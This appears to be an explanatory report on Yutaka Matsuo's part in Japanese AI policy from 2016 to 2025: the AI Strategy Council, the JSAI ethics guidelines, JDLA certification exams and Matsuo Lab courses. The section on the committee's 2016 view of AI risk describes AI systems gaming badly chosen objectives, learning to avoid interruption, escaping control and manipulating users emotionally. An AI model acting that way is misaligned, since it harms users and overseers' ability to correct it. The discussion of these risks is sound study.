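# Yutaka Matsuo and the University of Tokyo's Matsuo Lab in Japanese AI policy, 2016–2025

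## Matsuo's posts and how the AI Strategy Council works

Yutaka Matsuo is a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo who works on artificial intelligence, especially deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He graduated from the university in 1997 and received his doctorate there in 2002. He then worked at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a state research body, and was a visiting scholar at Stanford University in 2005. He returned to the University of Tokyo as an associate professor in 2007 and became a full professor in 2019. He leads a research group there, the Matsuo Lab. He has also led an ethics committee at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's academic society for AI researchers, and the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), a body of companies and academics.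 Since 2023 he has chaired the government's main panel of outside advisers on AI.

Much of the policy from these bodies is soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that carry no legal penalty but that the issuing body expects companies, researchers or officials to follow. Hard law is a statute that an authority can enforce. Members of the government panel discussed the range between the two at their first meeting. *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023), an account by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), records one opinion that arguing for one end or the other was unproductive.

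| From | Matsuo's post | Kind of body |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Chair, JSAI Ethics Committee | Committee of a learned society |
| 2017 | Chair, JDLA | Industry and academic association |
| 2021 | Member, Council for Achieving New Capitalism | Economic policy panel under the prime minister |
| 2023 | Chair, AI Strategy Council | Expert panel advising the government on AI |
| 2024 | Chair, AI Institutional Study Group | Panel on whether Japan needed an AI law |
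| 2024 | Chair, Tokyo AI Strategy Council | Panel of the Tokyo metropolitan government |
| 2025 | Chair, expert panel under the AI Promotion Act | Successor to the AI Strategy Council |

Matsuo joined the New Capitalism panel in 2021, although two biographies give 2023. His University of Tokyo staff profile, *Yutaka Matsuo*, lists the post with the AI Strategy Council and puts a single "since 2023" after the pair. A biography from Japan's development agency, JICA's *Yutaka Matsuo*, gives 2023 for both. Matsuo's own slides from May 2024, 松尾's *生成AIの動向と日本の展望* (2024), give 2021. The Cabinet Secretariat's minutes of the panel's first meeting, 内閣官房's *第１回新しい資本主義実現会議議事要旨* (2021), list him among the fifteen members from outside government who attended on 26 October 2021. He was therefore advising Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on economic policy more than a year before Kishida's government gave him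 the AI post.

### How an expert council works

The AI Strategy Council is an expert council (有識者会議), a panel of outsiders that deliberates and reports but cannot bind ministers. Japanese governments put many policy questions to such councils. Kishida announced this one on 9 May 2023 at a meeting with young executives from AI businesses, the news agency Jiji (時事通信) reported in *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). The members first met two days later.

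The Cabinet Office (内閣府), which supports the cabinet's work, publishes the Council's papers. One of them, 内閣府's *「ＡＩ制度研究会」の設置について（案）* (2024), is a draft decision on the later study group and gives the Council's full title, which identifies it as an "expert council for strengthening and promoting innovation policy". 内閣府's *「イノベーション政策強化推進のための有識者会議」の設置について* (2018) contains the seven clauses that govern every panel of that type. A committee of cabinet ministers adopted the clauses in 2018 and amended them in 2021. The head of that committee decides which topics get a panel, picks the members and names the chair. Under the committee's founding document, 内閣府's *統合イノベーション戦略推進会議の設置について* (2021), its head is the Chief Cabinet Secretary, the minister who coordinates the government's business. In the spring of 2023 that was Hirokazu Matsuno, so Matsuo's appointment was formally Matsuno's decision, without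 a vote by the other members or any scientific body.

The rules leave procedure and publicity to the panel's chair. Meetings are closed unless the chair opens them. The chair publishes the substance of the discussion, usually as minutes, and may withhold some or all of it. The chair also decides any matter of running the panel that the rules don't otherwise cover. The rules provide no separate staff for the chair, and the Cabinet Office handles the panel's business with help from the ministries.

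Officials took a substantial part in the Council's work in 2023. Hideki Murai, a special adviser to Kishida, led an AI Strategy Team of officials from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency and the ministries for communications, education, industry and foreign affairs, among others. At the Council's first meeting, Matsuo said he wanted to sort out the issues around AI and make them the scope of later discussion. Murai then presented the issues, and the members commented in turn. The whole meeting lasted forty minutes, according to the minutes, 内閣府's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). 内閣府's *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿* lists Murai, not Matsuo, as the moderator. Eleven days after the meeting, Murai's team had the compiling of the Council's issues paper on its own agenda, as 内閣府's *第4回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023) records, and it returned to the subject the following week. Officials as well as experts therefore worked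 on the Council's first paper, and nobody has published a breakdown of who wrote what.

A conclusion of the Council becomes policy only when ministers take it up. A government chart of the new arrangement, 総務省's *新たなＡＩの検討体制*, marks out three destinations:

- the Integrated Innovation Strategy, the yearly plan for science and technology that the cabinet adopts
- the yearly Basic Policies on the economy and public finances
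- Japan's work on international rules

On 8 June 2023 the ministers' committee approved both the year's draft strategy and the Council's issues paper, according to 内閣府's *第１６回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議 議事要旨* (2023). Officials circulated the papers and each minister agreed without a meeting. In February 2025 the committee received an interim report by the Council and the study group, again by circulation, but 内閣府's *第２１回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議 議事要旨* (2025) mentions no approval.

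The cabinet also gives the Council instructions. The Integrated Innovation Strategy, which the cabinet adopted in June 2024, provided the basis for the AI Institutional Study Group. On 19 July, without meeting, the Council adopted unchanged the Cabinet Office's draft decision naming Matsuo as chair and thirteen other people as members, as 内閣府's *第10回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024) records. When the group first met, on 2 August, Kishida gave it four principles: reconcile innovation with the handling of risk, keep the system flexible, follow international guidelines, and ensure that the government bought and used AI properly. According to 時事通信's *AI法規制で初会合 岸田首相「世界リードする議論を」* (2024), he called the meeting the start of a debate that included whether Japan needed legislation at all. Matsuo's group could still answer that question either way, but the prime minister had set the question and the criteria for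 judging the answer.

### The Council and the body it replaced

Before May 2023 the equivalent panel had three members. Its chair was Yuichiro Anzai, a cognitive scientist who had been president of Keio University and then head of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a research funding agency (東京財団政策研究所, *安西祐一郎*, 2020). The other two were Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories and Atsushi Shinjo of Keio. In minutes from September 2021, the panel has the same formal title that the Council later used, but a different short name in brackets (内閣府, *第８回 イノベーション政策強化推進のための有識者会議「ＡＩ戦略」（AI 戦略実行会議） 議事要旨*, 2021). Kishida's government changed the membership and short name of an existing type of panel, which fits JST's description of the change as a reorganisation.

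But the two bodies worked differently. Anzai's panel was a small steering group that could delegate detailed work. In that September 2021 decision, taken by circulation, its three members set up a separate group under Kitano to consider a new AI strategy. The group's members, listed in 内閣府's *「新ＡＩ戦略検討会議」の開催について* (2021), included a cybersecurity researcher and an energy company executive. The government had issued an AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in 2021 and 2022. The Council started instead from the sudden spread of ChatGPT and other generative AI, systems that produce text or images on request, and it brought a wider range of people into a single body.

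Three of its eight members worked at the University of Tokyo: Matsuo; Yoshihiro Kawahara, a professor in the same graduate school of engineering; and Arisa Ema of the university's Institute for Future Initiatives. The fourth academic was Shinichi Yamaguchi of the Center for Global Communications at the International University of Japan. Three members ran companies. Kitano, the only member who had also served on Anzai's panel, was by then chief executive of Sony Research. Kunihiro Tanaka headed Sakura Internet, a data-centre and cloud business, and Yohei Sadoshima headed Cork, an agency for manga artists and writers. The eighth member was Atsushi Okada, a lawyer at Mori Hamada & Matsumoto.

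No member came from a consumer group or a trade union. The 2024 study group had some consumer representation, with a member from a national association of consumer advisers. It also included Ryutaro Okada, executive director of the JDLA, which Matsuo chairs.

### Thirty minutes in June 2025

The Council held its fourteenth meeting on 2 June 2025, five days after parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, Japan's first general law on AI. The meeting ran from 18:30 to 19:00 at the prime minister's office. Five of the eight members attended: Matsuo, Okada, Kawahara, Sadoshima and Yamaguchi. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, Kishida's successor, also attended, with Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, and several junior ministers. The agenda covered the new law and the AI chapter of that year's Integrated Innovation Strategy. The minutes, 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), note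 that the Cabinet Office published papers on the law but withheld the draft chapter.

Kiuchi opened by thanking the members, and Matsuo by name, for their work on the law. He then listed what the law required next, which was a headquarters of ministers for AI strategy, a basic plan, guidelines, and information gathering. Four junior ministers provided their speeches in writing to save time. The members then spoke, Matsuo summed up, and Ishiba closed the meeting.

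The minutes record remarks by five members without naming them. The first praised the law for having no penalties, arguing that when a question is unclear, officials with the power to punish often become too cautious to use it, while a flexible law lets both officials and companies raise problems early. The second thought AI was moving too fast for detailed policies to be set in advance, and asked for incentives to train people and share data. The third said that Japan's entertainment industry was short of staff and that its creators, who distrusted AI because copyright rules lagged behind, might lose ground to foreign tools. The fourth warned of fabricated images and video in elections and wanted detection technology made in Japan. The fifth said the government had done well so far and should now push more aggressively, using AI and robots where the country was short of workers.

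Only four members besides the chair were in the room. Matsuo's summary covers the first four remarks and leaves out the fifth, which suggests that the fifth was his own. Its themes also match those of the statement that carries his name, in which he argued that Japan had more to gain from AI because it had been slow to adopt it, and mentioned medicine, public administration and robots. He also wanted more training at universities and technical colleges, more startups, and help for developing countries in building AI. The attribution remains a guess, since a clerk could have split one member's comments in two or added a note from an absent member.

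Ishiba then ordered a basic plan by winter, with a section on combining robots and AI. The minutes are not enough evidence that Matsuo's remarks led to that order. The industry ministry's written speech, submitted before any member spoke, described a robotics data project already under way. The law already provided for the headquarters, the plan and the guidelines. Half an hour is also very little time to change a prime minister's closing speech. If Matsuo influenced the government on robots, he most likely did so earlier, in conversations with officials or comments on drafts, which minutes of this kind don't record. The draft chapter was withheld, so nobody outside can compare it with the final version to see what the members changed.

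The minutes are better evidence of Matsuo's role in the meeting. He chose which points to repeat to the prime minister, summarizing each of the four speakers in one short point and softening their criticism. The first speaker had conceded that people disagreed about the law's weak enforcement, but Matsuo repeated only the advantages of having no penalties.

The Council's successor keeps a fuller record. At its first meeting, on 19 September 2025, the members talked for a hundred minutes, and 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回）議事概要* (2025) names the speaker of each remark. All eight members of the old Council sat on the new panel. This time the members elected the chair themselves, choosing Matsuo. In his one short paragraph of remarks, he said that Japan could compete with the right strategy and now had to turn plans into results. He was still chair in June 2026, according to 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回）議事概要*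 (2026).

### Posts outside government

Matsuo has held company posts throughout his time as the government's adviser. Since June 2019 he has been an outside director of SoftBank Group, the Japanese investment company that owns most of the chip designer Arm and has invested heavily in OpenAI. He has been technical adviser to Matsuo Institute Inc., a company linked to his laboratory, since 2020, and he joined the board of Panasonic Holdings in 2025. The University of Tokyo lists all three positions on the same page as his government posts.

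SoftBank chose him for his knowledge of AI. SoftBank Group's *Biography* (2024), which explains his nomination, acknowledges that he has no management experience and lists his service on government working groups among his qualifications. The company expects him to supervise management and advise on strategy. It also classes him as an "Independent Officer", a stock exchange category for outside directors who have no conflict of interest with ordinary shareholders. The category concerns his independence from SoftBank's management, not his work for the government.

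Matsuo's two roles overlapped in SoftBank's 2025 annual report. In *Driving Toward ASI with a Bold Balance of Offense and Defense*, his message in the report, Matsuo (2025) called the reasoning behind the AI Promotion Act "fundamentally sound", arguing that clear rules on privacy, security and accountability make people confident enough to adopt AI. He also defended SoftBank's investment in OpenAI against shareholders who thought the price too high. He described his task on the board as balancing the ambition of SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, with scrutiny on the shareholders' behalf.

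Business ties were part of the Council's design. Kitano and Tanaka ran technology companies while advising on technology policy, and the government listed their companies beside their names. The seven clauses of the Cabinet Office's 2018 rules don't cover members' outside interests, so any duty to declare them or to step aside from a discussion would have to come from another source, such as an employer's rules or a decision by the chair.

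## The JSAI Ethics Committee and its 2017 guidelines

In January 2014, JSAI publicly apologised for the cover of its journal. Matsuo took charge of the society's new Ethics Committee later that year, nine years before he began advising the cabinet on AI.

### The journal cover

The cover showed a young woman holding a broom, with a thick cable plugged into her back. The journal's covers had carried dense text and diagrams for decades, and JSAI wanted one that would attract more readers. It chose the drawing from about 100 ideas submitted to a public competition. The journal sold only 3,000 to 3,500 copies, but the drawing caused enough offence that JSAI published an apology on 9 January (AFP, *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover*, 2014). JSAI denied intending to discriminate against women, but conceded that people could take the picture to mean that women should clean.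 It added that AI is hard to draw because it has no physical form.

The journal's chief editor and his deputy signed the apology. AFP didn't name them, but Matsuo's biography in a 2016 article by the Ethics Committee lists him as head of the editorial committee for fiscal 2012 and 2013. Japan's fiscal year normally ends in March, so he was almost certainly the chief editor who apologised.

JSAI's own documents from 2016 and 2017 give 2014 as the Ethics Committee's founding year, but they don't say that the society created it because of the dispute. They mention the cover only in the 2016 article's biography of one member, Hiromitsu Hattori of Ritsumeikan University. According to the biography, the public reaction to the cover got Hattori interested in how AI and society affect each other, and he and others started a study group called AIR (Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility). Arisa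 Ema, a researcher in science and technology studies who later joined the AI Strategy Council, also co-founded AIR. Both were on the Ethics Committee by 2016, so the dispute influenced the committee at least through Hattori.

### Nine members and a fear of "three laws"

Matsuo's slides for JSAI's 2016 annual meeting list nine members. Six were academics: Matsuo, Hattori, Ema, Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University, Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo and Hideaki Takeda of the National Institute of Informatics.

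The other three came from outside academia. Satoshi Hase writes science fiction and fantasy novels, many of them about AI in the near future. Katsue Nagakura is a science writer and former newspaper reporter. Makoto Shiono, who trained in law, advised companies and government bodies on strategy at the consultancy IGPI.

The committee first tried to define AI ethics but failed. At a public debate in May 2017, which JSAI wrote up in detail, Matsuo recalled that the members had struggled to agree even on what AI was. They settled on a narrower goal, a code of conduct for researchers, as a basis for further discussion.

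Matsuo also wanted a text because, as he warned in the 2016 slides, people outside the field might respond to the fashion for AI by issuing something like "three laws of AI", after Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, without thinking it through. He didn't want AI ethics to become a tool of politics or marketing, and he thought researchers needed a public voice of their own to prevent it. In their 2016 article, the committee members wrote that they had long wanted a simple set of three laws for AI, but that the issues were too varied to fit into one.

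### From draft code to guidelines

The committee released a ten-article draft code on 6 June 2016 for debate at the annual meeting, with a note that it was not JSAI's official view. It received comments online and from ethics specialists and the journal's editorial committee, and finished a revised version in December. JSAI's board approved the revision in early 2017, and Matsuo announced it on 28 February in a statement for JSAI (2017). The final Ethical Guidelines have nine articles.

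| 2016 draft | 2017 guidelines | What the committee changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contribution to humanity | Article 1 | Added human dignity; turned a duty to remove threats to human safety into a duty to try |
| 2. Acting with integrity | Article 6 | Kept honest explanation of AI's limits, but no longer called it an obligation |
| 3. Fairness | Article 4 | Cut the list of grounds such as race, sex and disability; replaced a flat ban on discrimination with a duty to take care |
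| 4. Self-development | Article 8 | Added support for others who want to improve their skills |
| 5. Verification and warning | Article 7 | Kept the duty to warn society of potential dangers |
| 6. Enlightening society | Article 8 | Replaced enlightenment with learning from society and dialogue |
| 7. Obeying the law | Article 2 | Cut a clause on researchers who judge that the law doesn't fit the technology |
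| 8. Respect for others | Article 2 | Kept the ban on harm; cut the rules on unauthorised access and on repairing damage |
| 9. Privacy | Article 3 | Cut the rule on consent to new uses of personal data; referred to existing law instead |
| 10. Accountability | Article 7 | Cut the duty to demand an explanation from people who misuse AI; softened the protection of whistleblowers |
| None | Article 5 | Added safety and controllability |
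| None | Article 9 | Added compliance by AI itself |

Most of the changes made the text less demanding. The draft covered everyone who researches or develops AI and had them pledge to obey it, while the guidelines cover only JSAI's members, who are to try to act in line with them. Members must still respect the law, avoid harming others, handle personal data properly and warn the public about potential dangers in their own work. Matsuo's statement lists the groups that commented on the draft but doesn't link any change to a particular comment.

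Under the new Article 5, members accept responsibility for the safety and control of AI. They are to keep safety, controllability and any necessary confidentiality in mind, and to try to give users proper information and warnings. The committee didn't define controllability or set a test for it. It also removed its clearest description of unintended harm from the preamble. In the draft, the committee had written that AI's generality and potential autonomy could affect people in ways its developers couldn't foresee, and that research could do harm whatever its intention. The final preamble mentions only harm from misuse and abuse.

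The shift from enlightenment to dialogue changed how the researchers saw the public. Under the draft, researchers who thought society had a mistaken view of AI were to argue for what they believed correct, whereas under Article 8 members recognise that society has many voices and learn from it. Danit Gal, who handled outreach for an AI ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, said at the May 2017 debate that this willingness to learn was unusual, according to JSAI's summary.

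### Article 9

Under the last article, an AI must be able to follow the guidelines to the same standard as JSAI's members before it can become a member of society, or something close to one. Matsuo told the May 2017 audience that no such AI existed yet, and that the article was for advanced systems that researchers might one day build.

In his February statement for JSAI, Matsuo gave two justifications. First, Japanese researchers grew up with Astro Boy and Doraemon, cartoon robots who live among people, and he thought many Japanese could easily picture AI as part of society. Second, he wanted the article to start an argument about what it means to be a member of society and what it would mean for an AI to comply with ethical rules. He pointed to a debate in the European Union about legal personhood for robots.

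Gal questioned the article on both counts at the debate. She argued that people don't fully understand human intelligence, yet they build AI in their own image and expect it to be as accountable as a human. She also asked whether AI should have rights as well as obligations if it might become a member of society, which she thought the committee hadn't discussed. Matsuo again cited Astro Boy, along with the Japanese tradition of myriad gods, and repeated that the article was there to prompt such questions. Another panelist thought AI would need legal personhood. When Gal later asked about free expression, panelists replied that an AI partner would deserve it.

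Gal was right that the text grants AI nothing in return for compliance. The committee had considered legal status for AI before, but Article 9 includes none of those earlier ideas. In the 2016 article, its members imagined a category of "artificial persons" beside natural persons and companies, partly to handle liability for self-driving cars. They suggested that such entities might compete on safety as companies compete on profit.

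The article also fits badly with the other eight, which the committee wrote for human professionals. Article 8 obliges members to keep improving their abilities. Applied literally to an AI, it would require continual self-improvement, which many people feared. The committee probably didn't intend this, and Matsuo's explanation suggests that he cared more about the discussion than the drafting.

### No enforcement

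JSAI set no penalties for violating the guidelines and no procedure for checking compliance. Matsuo said in his statement for JSAI that the society had no immediate plan to check papers submitted to it or particular research projects. He wanted members and the public to reach some agreement first. If most of them then asked for a practical process, the committee would revise the guidelines.

The committee also had a modest aim. Matsuo described the guidelines as stating the obvious, that AI researchers work for society's benefit. He quoted with approval Professor Shun Tutiya's remark at the 2016 debate that the public first needed to know researchers were not "mad scientists". Because the guidelines were meant to reassure people and open a conversation, they hardly needed penalties, but they also give researchers little help with hard choices.

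In the 2017 debate, Shiono asked how people abroad were discussing autonomous weapons and how far engineers should get involved. Gal replied that such weapons already existed, and asked the panel whether they should develop a technology like that even if they could. According to JSAI's summary, some panelists wanted engineers to concentrate on good uses, while others doubted that anyone could tell in advance which uses were good and wanted a system for assessing misuse. Article 7 commits members to try to prevent misuse, but nobody used it to settle the question.

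A member of the public asked online whether the guidelines would restrict research. The panel said no, and hoped researchers would use them to reflect on their own work. Gal explained that IEEE's ethics document wasn't binding either, but that IEEE also writes technical standards, which can turn a recommendation into a specification that engineers follow.

### What the committee thought about AI risk in 2016

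In September 2016, between the draft and the final guidelines, the committee set out its view of AI risk in *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial Intelligence and Ethics"), published in the society's journal. Matsuo was lead author, and the other eight members also signed it. A footnote describes the contents as opinions on which the committee had nearly agreed, so they are views Matsuo was willing to sign rather than his alone. The Cabinet Office has a copy on its website.

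The members first addressed the fear that AI itself might turn on people. They blamed much of it on Hollywood, and noted that machines had long ago overtaken humans at calculation without disaster. They then discussed the more serious warnings in books by Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom and James Barrat, which they read as sharing the premise that an intelligence could rewrite and improve itself and escape human control. The members replied that nobody knew a workable way to build such a thing, and the experts on the committee mostly rejected the idea of risk from AI itself. By late 2026 the premise looked much less remote, as AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research.

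The members cited well-known researchers in support. Deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had complained that people confused intelligence with drives that humans evolved, such as the wish to survive or dominate. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. The article also cites a talk by AI researcher Toby Walsh called "Singularity may never be near", but the Japanese translation of the title makes the stronger claim that the singularity will never come.

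Even so, the members conceded that nobody could prove the risk was zero and that experts had misjudged technologies before. Two pieces of technical work persuaded them. One was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which the article summarises as three ways in which AI can do unintended harm:

- The designer gives the system the wrong objective. It may then cause damage as a side effect, or find a cheap way to score well without doing what the designer wanted.
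- The designer knows the right objective, but checking it is expensive, so the system has to extrapolate from a few examples.
- The objective is right, but the system has too little data or a poor model of the world. It may explore in dangerous ways, or make bad decisions in situations unlike its training.

The other was a study by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong of how to prevent a system that learns by trial and error from learning to avoid interruption. The press had called it an emergency stop button for AI. The members wrote that even experts could accept that these dangers were real.

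This is hard to reconcile with their rejection of risk from AI itself, because a system that pursues a badly chosen objective is dangerous even if no one misuses it. In a footnote, the members acknowledged that Bostrom's best-known scenario, in which an AI told to make paper clips turns people into raw material, describes the same problem of side effects. They accepted the mechanism but doubted that a machine would become powerful enough for it to be catastrophic, so their disagreement with Bostrom was largely about future capabilities.

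They considered human misuse the more realistic and urgent danger. Their first example was from July 2016, when police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. The members considered military use of AI unthinkable in Japan, but they wanted an early international debate and suggested that Japan might present itself as a country that used AI only for peace. Their second example was emotional manipulation. Six years before the release of ChatGPT, they argued that people become attached to anything that converses with them, and that a capable chatbot could lead users to buy things, do wrong or fall in love. They cited Chinese men who had fallen in love with the chatbot Xiaoice.

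On employment, the members agreed more with the consultancy McKinsey's view that AI would replace tasks within jobs than with predictions that half of all jobs would disappear. Here the article attributes one opinion to Matsuo himself, that Japan could make its industry more competitive by combining deep learning with manufacturing.

### After Matsuo

Matsuo stepped down as chair in 2018. According to JSAI's list of the committee's announcements, the committee has since awarded prizes for work on the ethical, legal and social issues of AI, and in 2022 it held a symposium on AI, creativity and copyright. The list also includes two statements in the society's name. On 25 April 2023, two weeks before Kishida announced the AI Strategy Council, JSAI issued a message on large generative models. On 13 June 2026 it published proposals to mark its fortieth anniversary.

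## Training and startups: the JDLA and the Matsuo Lab

Matsuo became chair of the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA) in June 2017, three months after he announced the JSAI guidelines. The JDLA aims to make Japanese industry more competitive through deep learning. Startups in the field had spent about a year arguing over what the association should do. In its first year, the members worked unpaid and met early in the morning and late at night, according to the JDLA's slides for a meeting with a minister in December 2018.

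Japan had lost out on the internet, and the JDLA's founders didn't want it to lose out again on deep learning. They also thought the term "AI" had become so loose it could cover anything, and that bad work would drive out good unless someone certified the people who understood the technology. Matsuo therefore calls examinations the association's "first and most important activity" in his chairman's message on its website.

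At the end of 2018 the JDLA had 19 companies as full members, 15 as supporting members and 12 individual experts. By July 2024 it had 46 full members, 49 supporting members and 25 public bodies, mostly prefectures and cities, according to slides by Ryutaro Okada, its executive director. The president of OpenAI Japan and a senior director at the chipmaker NVIDIA sit on its board, so companies that sell AI help to run the body that certifies their customers' staff. The board also includes Arisa Ema, Matsuo's colleague on the JSAI Ethics Committee and the AI Strategy Council.

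### The G test and the E qualification

The G test, for "generalists", covers what people need to know to use AI in a business. The E qualification is for engineers who build deep learning systems.

| | G test | E qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sit it | Anyone | People who finished a JDLA-accredited course in the past two years |
| Format | About 145 multiple-choice questions, in 100 minutes at home or 120 at a test centre | About 100 multiple-choice questions, in 120 minutes at a test centre |
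| Standard fee | 13,200 yen | 33,000 yen |
| First sitting | December 2017: 823 of 1,448 passed | September 2018: 234 of 337 passed |
| A sitting in 2026 | September: 11,475 of 14,908 passed | February: 911 of 1,317 passed |
| Total to mid-2024 | 80,087 passes from 121,123 attempts | 7,885 passes from 10,915 attempts |

One of the G test's sample questions in the same presentation (JDLA, 2018) is about "strong" and "weak" AI. In another, candidates must identify the false statement about the EU's data protection law. The answer is the claim that a Japanese company with no base in the EU can ignore it. A sample question for the E qualification (JDLA, 2018) shows part of a program that trains a neural network. Candidates must supply the missing line, which adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error.

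The accredited courses for engineers include many programming exercises. The JDLA (2018) requires these courses because it doubts that a short exam can measure an engineer's ability. The same doubt applies more strongly to the G test, which has no required course.

Okada's totals stop in mid-2024. oaoage's *G検定 2027年1月の試験日と申込み期間（1/8まで）・合格率*, on an exam-listing site, gives the JDLA's results for five G test sittings in 2026. They had 53,010 candidates, more than twice as many as in all of 2023, and 41,978 passed. Adding these to Okada's totals gives at least 174,000 attempts and 122,000 passes, even without the sittings in between. The JDLA's totals add up the sittings, so anyone who retakes the test is counted again. Price also affects attendance. In July 2020, during the pandemic, the JDLA halved the fee and attendance doubled to 12,552, according to JDLA announcements collected on the bookmarking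 site はてなブックマーク.

Three of the 2026 sittings had a test-centre version alongside the home version, as the textbook publisher TAC explained in *更新版 G検定の試験概要* (2026). Candidates at test centres did worse all three times. In September, 80% passed at home and 63% at a centre, although those at a centre had 20 more minutes for about the same number of questions. Candidates at centres may have prepared less, or those at home may have found it easier to look up answers.

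Outsiders can't easily find out, because the JDLA publishes neither the pass mark nor the scores. Without them, researchers also can't compare the later careers of people who barely passed and people who barely failed, which would be a good way to learn whether the certificate itself helps. When the Miyagi prefectural government presented the G test at a seminar, its charts of successful candidates used the JDLA's own figures (宮城県, 2023).

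The JDLA has been less successful with generative AI. It created a short test on the subject, which 1,911 people took in December 2024, but has since dropped it, according to oaoage's *E資格 2027年2月の試験日と申込み期間（12/1〜）・合格率*. A rival association, GUGA, had 21,752 candidates for its own generative AI exam in June 2026 and more than 110,000 in under three years, according to クラウド Watch's *GUGAの「生成AIパスポート試験」、2026年6月試験で累計受験者数が11万名を突破* (2026).

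Exam preparation is also a business, and at least one JDLA board member's company benefits when there are more candidates. Ehime University's G test course for December 2026 uses online material from a company called zero to one, whose founder and chief executive, Takashi Takekawa, is on the JDLA's board.

### Policy work and the model guidelines

The JDLA also advises public bodies. By the end of 2018 it had made proposals to the industry ministry, which was drafting guidelines on contracts for AI and data. Ema chaired the JDLA's public policy committee, which held sessions for members on copyright reform and the EU's rules for profiling people from their data.

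The JDLA uses study groups for longer work. Under its 2020 guide to running them, the board picks the topics and appoints each chair, normally one of its directors. The guide allots 20 minutes of each meeting to a talk, 20 to discussion and 60 to socialising. After its meetings, the group writes a report, which the JDLA publishes once the board approves it.

A JDLA group on AI governance began in July 2020 and entered a second phase in September 2021. It defined governance broadly, as how different parties manage and evaluate AI. The group also took up training, the JDLA's main interest. According to JDLA's *AIガバナンスとその評価研究会（第Ⅱ期）第5回 開催報告* (2022), speakers at the group's December 2021 meeting discussed data science education and digital training for companies.

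On 1 May 2023, ten days before the AI Strategy Council first met, the JDLA published model guidelines for using generative AI in organisations. They are a free template for companies and local governments to use in writing rules for their staff. The JDLA tells employers to add or change rules to suit what their staff will use generative AI for. In his introduction, Matsuo wrote that many individuals already used tools such as ChatGPT and that organisations were beginning to try them. The JDLA revised the guidelines in October 2023.

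The guidelines are soft law, but an employer that adopts them can enforce them as workplace rules. They came out almost a year before the government's AI Guidelines for Business.

### From an open course to a company

Students at the Matsuo Lab start with a course called Global Consumer Intelligence (GCI), which covers Python programming, machine learning and business uses. They can go on to advanced courses on subjects such as deep learning and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some then intern on the lab's projects with companies, and some take entrepreneurship courses and found a firm. In his April 2025 slides for the communications ministry, Matsuo presents GCI as the starting point for everything else.

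The laboratory runs about 25 company projects at a time. It has worked on object detection for the self-driving company Tier IV, on advertising slots for the broadcaster Nippon TV, and on software that finds tiny bleeds in brain scans to help doctors diagnose dementia. For Panasonic, it developed an AI version of the founder, Konosuke Matsushita, to study and pass on his philosophy. Matsuo became a director of Panasonic's parent company in 2025.

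Donations fund at least four of the courses. In his May 2024 slides, Matsuo lists GCI and the courses on AI management, entrepreneurship and world models (AI that learns to predict its surroundings) as endowed courses, the term Japanese universities use for teaching funded by donations. He doesn't name the donors or give amounts. According to an earlier biography, Matsuo's post from 2014 was attached to GCI. Google, also a partner, announced a programme with the laboratory in June 2024 to train people and build generative AI for local problems in all 47 prefectures by 2027.

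| Fiscal year | Enrolment, all courses | Of which GCI |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 | 139 |
| 2015 | 173 | 145 |
| 2016 | 363 | 184 |
| 2017 | 936 | 258 |
| 2018 | 989 | 455 |
| 2019 | 1,635 | 1,119 |
| 2020 | 2,497 | 1,381 |
| 2021 | 3,748 | 1,404 |
| 2022 | 5,659 | 2,569 |
| 2023 | 12,480 | 4,923 |
| 2024 | 27,122 | More than 9,000 |
| 2025 (plan) | 70,000 | Not given |

The 2024 figure exceeded a target of 25,000. About 7,000 of those enrolments were in AI management and about 4,000 in large language models. The table shows that many people want to learn about AI and that the laboratory can attract them. But Matsuo's slides don't include completion rates, and he doesn't say in them whether a student on two courses counts twice, so the number of people who finished a course could be much lower than 27,122.

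The laboratory offers more than 30 courses a year in web engineering, data science, deep learning and entrepreneurship. None of the courses named in the 2024 slides is about AI safety or ethics, and the 2025 slides don't list either subject as a research topic. Lecturers may still cover them within other courses. Matsuo and his committee accepted in 2016 that AI systems with badly chosen objectives were a real danger, but he hasn't given that problem a visible place in his teaching programme.

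Matsuo also suggested training young people for the Global South, among several ideas in his May 2024 slides. His biography on the website of TICAD 9, the 2025 summit on African development, mentions no training programme for Africa.

### Startups and a language model

By April 2025 the laboratory counted 35 startups, up from 23 a year earlier. Two had gone public, in April 2015 and September 2017, and other companies had acquired or taken stakes in three. "Matsuo Lab startup" is a registered trademark. To qualify for the name, a firm must have a founder from the laboratory or the laboratory's support, show growth potential, share the laboratory's philosophy and help train the next generation. Because the laboratory selects the firms, the list can't show how many of its students' companies failed.

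One of the best-known startups is ELYZA, which develops large language models. In March 2024 it agreed a capital and business alliance with the telecoms group KDDI. ELYZA gained access to KDDI's computing power and became the centre of the group's generative AI strategy. It plans to go public after growing within the KDDI group.

The laboratory also supports much smaller firms from *kosen*, the technical colleges that students enter at about 15. One such firm, wavelogy, analyses sound, and by April 2025 it had begun trials with KDDI and the cities of Nagasaki and Utsunomiya to find leaks in water pipes. Another, D-YOROZU, builds software and hardware to order for banks, power companies, farms and care providers.

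*Kosen* students can also enter a national deep learning contest, in which venture capitalists value each project as if it were a company and the highest valuation wins. The judges valued the 2024 winner, a device to prevent telephone fraud, at 400 million yen, though nobody was required to invest at that price.

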